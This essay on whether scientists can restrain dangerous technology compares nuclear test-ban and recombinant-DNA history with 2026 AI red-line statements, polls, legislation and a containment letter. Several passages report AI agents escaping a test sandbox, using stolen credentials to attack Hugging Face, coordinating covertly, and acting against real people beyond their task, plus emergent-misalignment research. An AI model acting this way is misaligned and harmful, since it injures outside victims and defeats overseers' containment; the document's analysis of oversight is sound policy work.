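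The historian Lawrence Wittner, in his three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, argues that protest of this kind is the main reason governments accepted limits on nuclear weapons. He used government records to show that officials who saw little military sense in a ban still worried about the political damage further tests would do. One of his better pieces of evidence is that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began a testing moratorium in November 1958, although they had not agreed on any way to monitor one another. Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave the women's movement, the campaign group SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling more credit for moving the president than he gave the arms controllers inside the government. Wiesner was one of those arms controllers, so he had no obvious reason to play down their influence.

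The moratorium is also evidence that protest has limits. The Soviet Union, whose leaders did not have to answer to voters, ended it in September 1961. Even in the United States, Kennedy shaped public opinion as well as responding to it. Early letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty, and he encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it. Support in the polls rose from about half to about 80 percent in the summer of 1963, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Private experts could not have secured those votes, but some of the public pressure came from the White House.

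### What could separate the two accounts

The treaty's terms favour Wittner's view that public pressure drove it, rather than private expert channels. The treaty stopped fallout, which people feared, and left out the black boxes, which were the experts' technical solution. The timing of leaders' concessions is another test. If Wittner is right, leaders should have softened when protest grew, rather than once experts solved a technical problem.

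The history after the 1963 test ban treaty also supports this view. Once tests moved underground, the fallout largely stopped and so did most of the protest. Pugwash went on meeting, and seismologists became much better at detecting explosions. But the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, after experts had worked for over thirty years with little public pressure behind them. Weak public pressure may not be the only reason for the delay, because the armed forces also had stronger reasons to keep underground tests than atmospheric ones.

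The case of biological weapons is evidence against this view. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly on the advice of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger well. No protests against them had come close in size to those against nuclear fallout. But American generals didn't think much of the weapons, so Nixon gave up little by renouncing them.

More cases like these, with only one kind of pressure, would help most. Records of what leaders told their closest colleagues, especially in Moscow, would also help, because leaders publicly credit whoever it is convenient to credit. On present evidence, public pressure seems to explain better than Pugwash does why Western governments wanted a test ban, but Evangelista's account of trusted scientists still looks stronger for the Soviet side.

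### Karpf's case against company self-rule

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, answered Amodei's September essay five days after it appeared. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to business, because Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Much of the argument is about Amodei's embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei cites, work inside banks because the state requires it, and that banks heed them for fear of enormous fines. Without that threat, he argues, everything depends on who pays the evaluators. If the company's own investors pay them as much as its engineers earn, they have a stake in its success, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will sooner or later apply for a job there. He expects the result to resemble the relationship between Enron,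 the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books.

Karpf also says that Anthropic favours rules that would give it an advantage over its rivals, such as requiring them to adopt the tests it already runs. His remedy, stated most plainly in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is strict liability enforced by an adversarial government. He argues that companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay heavily whenever their products hacked a website.

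In his second essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by asking for the law to back the evaluators. He doesn't answer the complaint that a company is drafting the rules for its own industry. Karpf wants regulators, not the public, to set the pace, but regulators are unlikely to stay adversarial for long unless voters want them to.

### Three texts that look beyond expert opinion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed at its launch, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent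 AI*, and the total later passed 71,000.

The institute followed it in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose 33 principles cover subjects from children's chatbots to monopolies. The third text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, deals with AI and nuclear weapons together. It came from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, which brought together Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders near Rome in July.

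| | Superintelligence statement | Pro-Human Declaration | Rome Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | Anyone who wishes to sign | 908 individuals and 313 organisations | Over a dozen Nobel laureates |
| **Main limits on AI** | No superintelligence until both conditions hold | The same, and no systems designed to be able to copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | No fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it; no automated decision to launch a nuclear weapon |
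| **Whom it asks to act** | Nobody by name | Mostly companies, under outside oversight | Governments, developers and researchers |
| **The public's role** | Can refuse even a safe system | The same, and must support major changes to work and society | Education, above all of the young |

Under the first two texts, the public could reject a superintelligent system even if every computer scientist agreed that it was safe. Neither text explains who would measure public support or how much would be enough, so a government could claim to have that support after a favourable poll.

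The Rome Declaration sets no such condition and is closer to the IDAIS statements, though it gives companies a larger role. Pugwash's involvement is new. Its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) names Pugwash as an organising partner and gives "public awareness and momentum" as one purpose of the meeting, a change for an organisation that made its name through private conversations. But the declaration gives the public little to do. The laureates who met in Chicago a year earlier to discuss nuclear war were more direct. The University of Chicago reports that they wanted scientists, civil society and faith groups to press leaders to reduce the threat.

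### What the polls asked

Americans are uneasy about AI, but how uneasy depends on the question. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the reason Trump gives for not slowing down. This gap is more informative than the support for human control alone, which is easy to agree with.

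For *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February. It asked whether the development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 69 percent agreed while 9 percent disagreed. The margin of error is 4.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give, but the gap between the two groups is far larger.

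The wording matters more, because respondents read the institute's own principle but nothing about the possible downsides of a prohibition. The institute's claim of an 8-to-1 majority for human control comes from another question in the same survey, which made people choose between two packages. One combined human control with protected children, strong privacy and accountable companies, while the other combined fast progress, few rules and markets deciding what works. Neither package suited someone who wanted both fast progress and protected children.

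Campaigners also overstate their poll results. An earlier poll for the institute, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, and that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed, based on the second figure, that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But the 95 percent must include people who were unsure and people who wanted only modest regulation.

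Even so, three polls with different questions found majorities of 64 percent or more on the cautious side, and the two surveys about superintelligence had fairly similar results. But commentators at The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, think public opinion on AI is still forming. Few respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, so politicians may not yet expect to lose an election over it.

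### From statements to a bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. These traits are close to three of the five Beijing red lines. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

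The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it. It would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it, so it is unlikely to become law before 2029.

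Sanders's speech to the Senate on 2 December shows how a statement can reach the public through a politician. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reports that he drew on warnings from Hinton and Bengio and on the thousand or more signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. Most of those signatories had asked for the means to slow down later, but Sanders used their names to support a pause now and a permanent ban. Scientists who take their case to the public can't control how others use it, a risk that was much smaller in Pugwash's private meetings.

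The bill also tests the objection that broad coalitions agree only on vague wording. Signatories of the Pro-Human Declaration range from Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser, and they agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. When Sanders and Casar turned the wish for a prohibition into a bill, one signatory, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". His positions are consistent because the declaration wants a prohibition that can end, and the bill's would not. For the same reason, the 69 percent in the February poll can't be counted as supporters of this bill. The objection seems right about details, but a vague text can still be useful if it shows politicians in both parties that acting on AI won't isolate them, and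 more detailed bills can follow.

### Brief attention and technical thresholds

Public attention fades, as it did after the 1963 test ban. Supporters of this view can reply that a short burst of attention can be enough if it produces a law, and the test ban has outlasted the protests by six decades. But AI rules would need more upkeep. An explosion in the atmosphere is easy to recognise and its definition never needs updating, whereas an AI regulator would have to revise its tests with every generation of models while companies lobbied it and most voters paid little attention.

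People pay attention for longer when an issue affects them locally. In November voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Sanders called this an unmistakable message to Congress. Such votes give the public leverage over companies that depend on data centres, though a company blocked in one town can build in another. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its use of water and electricity, so the votes are weak evidence that they would defend a limit on what the models may do.

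Voters can't judge technical thresholds, but this is only a partial objection to letting the public set the limits. Voters can decide, through the people they elect, how much risk is acceptable, and leave an agency to turn that into numbers, as they do with permitted drug doses and the thickness of reactor walls.

Turning such limits into numbers is difficult, though, as the bill's text shows. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Models already on sale arguably do that, and models have deceived people in tests. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a department that read these definitions literally might have to withdraw products that millions of people use. The bill's expert advisory board and the superintelligence statement's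 demand for scientific consensus also return part of the decision to scientists. Those scientists would need to be independent of the companies and still understand what the companies have built.

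## Whether outside scientists still know enough to be heeded

Outside scientists who know the best AI systems well may be hard to find, but expert knowledge didn't ensure that governments heeded nuclear physicists. Between 1945 and 1949, scientists who knew as much about nuclear weapons as anyone alive advised the American government three times not to build or use them as it planned, and failed to persuade it each time. Critics of red-line statements conclude that nobody needs to listen to an AI professor, who may know less about the best systems than a new OpenAI employee. Their argument assumes the usual account, that physicists had leverage because ministers couldn't understand the bomb without them.

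### Three warnings from the bomb's own scientists

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) to the committee that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb. They advised against using it on Japan without warning and proposed showing it first to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an international agreement needed. They also argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium could protect the American lead for long, because the basic physics was common knowledge, and they thought other countries might catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years, but it tested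 its first bomb in 1949.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. Four days later the committee's own Science Panel (Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer) reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The authorities later inked out sentences in every copy of the Franck Report, as Wellerstein (2012) describes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

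Leo Szilard, one of the seven, appealed to the president instead. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 69 colleagues also signed, is dated 17 July, the day after the test. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had then refused to surrender. Szilard had sent an earlier draft to the physicist Edward Teller, and in his covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he described it as based on "purely moral considerations". Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to *Szilard Petition*, the Nuclear Museum's page about it. Two lists in the project's files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and Gene Dannen, who published the documents, thinks officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

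By 1949 some of the same people had a formal right to advise. Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, and Fermi was a member. After the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether it was doing enough for the country's defence. The members met the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's intelligence staff. The General Advisory Committee (1949) then advised the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although its members thought it more likely than not that such an effort would succeed within five years. Six of the eight members present signed an annex, which appears in Oppenheimer's *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949), saying that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military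 advantage". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

Lilienthal agreed with the committee, but his fellow commissioners were divided. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told the president that they could not finally settle the question. Teller and Lawrence lobbied for the bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, later concluded that the committee had been basically correct (York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). Its chairman, Oppenheimer, still lost his security clearance after a 1954 hearing at which his questioner quoted the annex back at him (Time, *The Oppenheimer Case*).

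None of these scientists failed because they knew too little. Franck and Szilard could not get a hearing, and although the General Advisory Committee did, Truman could find eminent physicists who disagreed with it. All three texts also dealt largely with war, diplomacy or morality, where training in physics carries less authority. Franck's group wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, and the Science Panel disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems. Scientists did better in the test-ban talks, where governments wanted the answer to a technical question.

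### Four kinds of expertise

A scientist can know how to build a dangerous technology, what existing systems can do, what the general risks are, or how to verify a limit. An expert in one of these may know little about the others, so we should ask who had each kind of knowledge in the two fields.

| Expertise | Who had it for nuclear weapons, around 1960 | Who has it for frontier AI, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
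| **How to build the system** | Government weapons laboratories | The companies, though outsiders can build smaller models |
| **What current systems can do** | The same laboratories and the armed forces | The companies, and outsiders for models they are able to use |
| **What the risks are in general** | Scientists inside and outside government | Scientists inside and outside the companies |
| **How to verify a limit** | Seismologists and other specialists, many of them in government | Nobody has a tested system, but outsiders have written many of the proposals |

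The Pugwash physicists were less well informed than is usually assumed, and many had no access to current weapon designs. Joseph Rotblat had left the bomb project in 1944, years before the hydrogen bomb existed. After the American test at Bikini in 1954, he used a Japanese scientist's measurements of the fallout on a fishing boat to work out that much of the explosion's energy came from splitting uranium, which made the bomb far dirtier than the public had been led to believe. He could do this because a nuclear test scatters evidence over thousands of miles, whereas training an AI model leaves nothing comparable for outside scientists to collect.

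Knowledge of how to verify a limit has moved more clearly to outsiders. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) was an attempt to separate "safe" nuclear activities, which countries could pursue alone, from "dangerous" ones that an international authority would run. The government had appointed the five consultants who wrote it, three of whom were company executives. In AI, people outside both government and the companies do much of this work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving current applications in use. The institute trains no frontier models.

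Verifying a limit on AI takes more inside knowledge than verifying a nuclear test ban did. A seismologist could detect an explosion without knowing how the bomb worked. Anyone who wants to cap the computing power used in training has to know how capable a model a given amount can produce, and that capability rises as algorithms improve. The companies keep their best algorithms secret. Outsiders can design the inspections and the seals on the chips, but they may set the cap far too high unless someone from a company tells them what its latest methods can do.

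### How far universities have fallen behind

Universities lost their lead in building AI well before the current boom. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from about 21 percent in 2004.

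Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025, one from a university, and five from companies and universities working together. The figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which picks notable models by hand for reasons such as state-of-the-art performance or frequent citation. A different list might include a few more academic models, but no plausible list would close a gap of 87 to one.

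The main reason is computing power. The index shows that companies train the models that use the most of it, though it gives no totals for universities. Stanford's Marlowe cluster has 248 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI's Colossus opened in 2024 with about 100,000, which at full use could do in a day what would take Marlowe more than a year.

The movement of talent to industry has become less one-sided in the last few years. About 63 percent of the new AI PhDs who graduated in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry and 32 percent to academia, according to Stanford HAI. But industry hired 280 new PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while academia went from 79 to 145, which Stanford HAI describes as the reversal of a decade-long trend. The increase means that universities are not simply running out of people who understand the field, though two years of data can't establish why it happened,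 and graduates who stay at a university still won't have the chips.

Academics still wrote 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5 percent from industry. But the literature covers less and less of what matters. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with fully open training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their biggest models or how much data they trained them on.

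Smaller developers can narrow the gap in some areas. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The institute did this largely by choosing its training data more carefully. Outsiders therefore still know a good deal about building capable models, but much less about building the most capable ones, which are usually the subject of red lines.

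### What an unreleased model hides

The most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an API, which lets customers send the model requests and receive replies. A researcher can put thousands of questions to such a model and count the bad answers, but can't examine its internal workings or easily tell whether a bad answer comes from the model or from a filter the company added. Outsiders can't question an unreleased model at all.

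The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how much this can conceal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with a more capable research system that nobody outside the company could use. The models broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not say until days later that its own models were responsible. The following month, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described new evidence that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand.

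An outside scientist who began studying GPT-5.6 Sol as soon as it came out would have been studying the weaker of the two attackers, and would not have known how often OpenAI's models had tried something similar. The Future of Life Institute relayed an allegation from insiders that the company had seen such behaviour before without telling the public. The allegation is weak evidence, because the institute is a campaign group and its sources are anonymous, but outsiders have no way to check it.

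Companies have become more secretive by at least one measure. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the AI Index. The Transparency Index's compilers also changed the questions and added new companies, so the fall overstates how much any one company has reduced its disclosures.

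### What outsiders can still find out

Outside researchers have sometimes found dangers in models before the companies that made them. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them outside the large companies, used OpenAI's paid customisation service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. They found a weaker version of the effect in open-weight models, whose internals other researchers could study. OpenAI's researchers later studied why it happens. The discovery required a good idea and access to a released model, but not a frontier company's computing power.

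But what researchers learn from an open-weight model may not hold for a stronger model that they can study only if its developer gives them access. Some independent evaluators test models before release, but usually by agreement with the developer. In September more than 100 AI experts published a letter asking for more independent oversight of the leading companies, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs at the world’s top AI companies*.

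Government institutes have a stronger position. Britain's AI Security Institute employs scientists who test frontier models, some before release, and no company pays their salaries. But they still depend on companies and governments for access. The Trump administration stopped American companies from giving the institute early access to their models and lifted the block only on 11 October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

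Access to dangerous models also creates new risks. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted the agents' internet connections, began to monitor tests as they ran and redesigned the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A university department that obtained the same models would need similar security, which few could afford.

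The International AI Safety Report gives governments an account of what outsiders know. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. It reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks but makes no policy recommendations. Ministers who want to know what scientists agree on about the general risks have a better source than any minister had on nuclear weapons in 1957. But the report depends heavily on published evidence, so it offers little about a model that a company finished last month and hasn't disclosed.

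### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, hundreds of scientists from 34 countries published a letter on how to contain AI systems that can hack. It names no ability that such systems must never have, so it doesn't quite fit the definition of a red-line statement. It is still a good test of what outside scientists can contribute, because they wrote it just after the companies had shown that they could not always contain their own models.

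*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) has 420 signatories, including Hinton and Bengio. Many are computer security specialists, such as Dan Boneh of Stanford, David Basin of ETH Zurich and Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University. Their main request is that organisations developing, deploying or testing models that can hack should adopt strong containment immediately and, at first, keep these models "airgapped" (disconnected from the internet).

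The signatories also want an international body to set standards for connecting models to the internet more safely and to record containment failures. Organisations would have to report every failure to the body, which would eventually publish the reports. The signatories give governments a surprisingly small role. They would set up the body "in consultation with governments" and other experts, but don't say who would create it or give it authority. Reuters reported that the researchers wanted independent oversight and considered voluntary commitments insufficient. The letter itself is milder, since it mentions neither inspectors nor penalties.

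The signatories based their case almost entirely on what others had chosen to reveal. Their first sentence refers to security failures that "multiple organizations have disclosed", and they present no incident that outside scientists had discovered. Hugging Face is a partial exception, because it was a victim and reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI took responsibility. If the companies had kept quiet about failures that harmed nobody outside, the signatories would have had a much weaker case. Relying on disclosure also gives companies a reason to keep quiet, since a company that admits a failure invites criticism that its more secretive rivals escape. Compulsory reporting would remove the advantage of secrecy and give scientists the information they lacked when they wrote the letter.

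Their advice depended much less on the companies. Computer scientists have studied for decades how to confine hostile programs, and much of that work took place in universities. David Lie of the University of Toronto told BetaKit that he and others drafted the letter after talking to people in both the AI and the security communities (Nichols, 2026, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A professor of computer security may well know more about containment than the people who train the models.

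Advisers can also recommend airgapping without knowing details such as which flaw OpenAI's models exploited, because a model with no internet connection can't attack a company over the internet. But airgapping makes tests less realistic, which is why the British institute had given its agents a connection. It also can't be used for a product that customers reach online. The signatories acknowledged that the right balance is hard to find, and finding it will take detailed knowledge of how models behave that only their developers now have.

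It is too soon to tell whether the letter has changed anything. Two politicians who have spoken about AI oversight took their positions before it appeared. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had suggested an international "technology stability board" to deal with testing, release and incident reports. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to handle rogue systems.

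### When the experts disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the incidents mainly to poor engineering and does not see them as signs of an existential risk. Several security specialists similarly argue in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) that companies can largely control the threat with established security measures. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, expects robust containment to take years to build and thinks more models may escape in the meantime unless developers deliberately slow down.

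The two sides agree on more than it seems, though a politician could use their dispute as a reason to do nothing. If the fault lies in the engineering, companies should build better containment, which is what the letter asks for. The letter accepts that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary security practice, but says that better alignment is needed as well. LeCun may have other reasons not to sign, but his diagnosis does not justify companies leaving their test environments as they are.

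The disagreement matters much more for red lines about future systems, because a company can fix a faulty test environment after an incident, but a ban on self-improving AI has to come before the disaster it is meant to prevent. Scientists differ widely about the risks from such systems. In a survey from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10 percent or more. The models have improved greatly since then, so today's answers may be different. In 2023, at least, the field as a whole was not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because its members did not share the beliefs about cause and effect that his definition requires. The IDAIS signatories come much closer, but a government that dislikes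 their advice can easily find other experts.

Better access would settle some of these disagreements. Full records of what OpenAI's agents did before the attack would help show how much of the failure came from the agents' aims and how much from a weak test environment. But Hinton and LeCun could read every record and still disagree about superintelligence, because nobody can inspect a system that doesn't exist yet. The General Advisory Committee and Teller likewise had the same secret information in 1949 and reached opposite conclusions.

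### Can independence make up for lost access?

Because they are independent, outside scientists can speak more freely than Franck's group could. The Franck Report carried a notice that the Espionage Act prohibited showing it to unauthorised people, so scientists who knew about the bomb could not tell the public. Bengio can tell anyone what he knows about AI, but the difficulty now is getting outsiders access to the companies' work.

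Distance from the work may also improve judgement. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work by 1945. They had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, who were still building the bomb. Researchers inside AI companies are in a position like that of the Los Alamos scientists, because they have a model to finish and, in many cases, shares whose value depends on it. An outsider is better placed to ask whether anyone should build the next model.

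How much outside scientists' independence makes up for their lost access depends on what a government wants to know. An independent scientist may be the best person to say whether self-improving AI is dangerous in principle, or what inspectors would need to see. Agreement between Chinese and American scientists on these questions is also something no company can supply. But independence doesn't help a scientist judge whether a particular model has crossed one of the Beijing red lines if they have never tested it. For that, the government would do better to ask the company's own safety staff and then have someone independent check their answers.

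An outside evaluator needs access that the company can't withdraw. Evaluators who publish an embarrassing result may not get to see the next model, and knowing this may lead them to soften the result. A legal right to examine models would remove that threat. The EU has gone some way towards this by letting its AI Office appoint outside experts to examine a model. An expert appointed this way could have both access and independence, which hardly anyone at Pugwash had. But the office would have to use the power and find experts who have kept up with the companies' research without joining one of them.

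## What happened when scientists had to persuade companies before

An expert with both access and independence still has to get a company to act. Scientists faced that problem twice in the 1970s. Molecular biologists paused some of their own genetic engineering experiments, shortly before the field became an industry, after months spent mostly persuading one another. Atmospheric chemists warned that a profitable family of chemicals was destroying the ozone layer, and it took them fourteen years to persuade the chemical company DuPont.

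### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. He planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object that the result might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In an interview with Discover, Berg recalled that he first told Pollack to go to hell. He then decided he could not be sure the work was safe, and postponed part of it.

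Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, also in California, used an enzyme that leaves sticky ends when it cuts DNA. Any two pieces cut with it will join, whatever organisms they come from, which made a difficult procedure fairly easy. Colleagues who heard about this at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

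Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published their answer in the journal Science in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), they asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins that they did not already make
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell

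They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to have a committee write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The signatories wanted a delay, so their letter is not quite a red-line statement. It was also unusual in being addressed to the people who did the experiments. Two of the signatories, Boyer and Cohen, had just been combining resistance genes in bacteria, so they were asking themselves to stop as well. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that everyone observed the moratorium, but both had helped to lead the effort, and nobody was inspecting laboratories.

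The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes about 150 scientists arguing for three and a half days in a chapel. Its list of participants includes only about six people from company laboratories, including those of Merck and General Electric. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without elaborate rules. On the third evening, a lawyer described what a court might do if somebody fell ill and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the research. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

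Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted making the experiments safer by using organisms too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Researchers could then do much the same work at lower risk, with stricter laboratory precautions for the more worrying experiments. On the last morning the participants agreed to resume most of the research under such safeguards and to keep a few experiments off limits. Four or five people voted against, including Watson and Cohen.

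Several things made the pause easier to keep. Researchers controlled their own experiments, so no employer with other interests was likely to overrule them. The limits covered a small part of the field and lasted about seven months. A scientist who ignored the limits would also have gained little. Biologists compete for credit and would have had to publish a forbidden experiment to get it, whereas a company can profit from an experiment it never publishes.

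A government can keep its experiments secret too. Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. The organisers had deliberately left hostile uses off the agenda, so the Asilomar agreement is poor evidence that scientists can restrain a rival state.

### Why the guidelines did not bind companies

On 23 June 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on the conclusions of the Asilomar conference. They required a level of physical containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and exit showers. Many experiments also required bacteria weakened so that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

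NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and that it expected others to adopt them. It had power because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold support (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*). Even so, in early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a carrier for the gene that NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the results.

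The government could not threaten to withdraw grants from companies that paid for their own research. In *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, officials acknowledged that no law let the government make private institutions comply. They instead offered faster handling of patent applications to companies that certified their compliance, "either in whole or in part".

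Congress could have closed the gap, but two major bills that got through committee in 1977 and 1978 never reached the floor, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for members of Congress. A third bill, in 1980, would have required companies to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, but Congress took no action on it. Some states and towns passed their own rules.

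Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, according to Johnson. The bills in Congress were a warning of what might happen if they behaved badly, and many of their scientists came from the universities that had accepted the rules. Compliance also became cheaper as the industry grew. By 1978 NIH had concluded that the original guidelines were stricter than necessary. In 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Companies therefore never had to choose for long between the guidelines and a valuable product. Their record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what they would have done if the danger had proved real and the rules had stayed expensive to follow.

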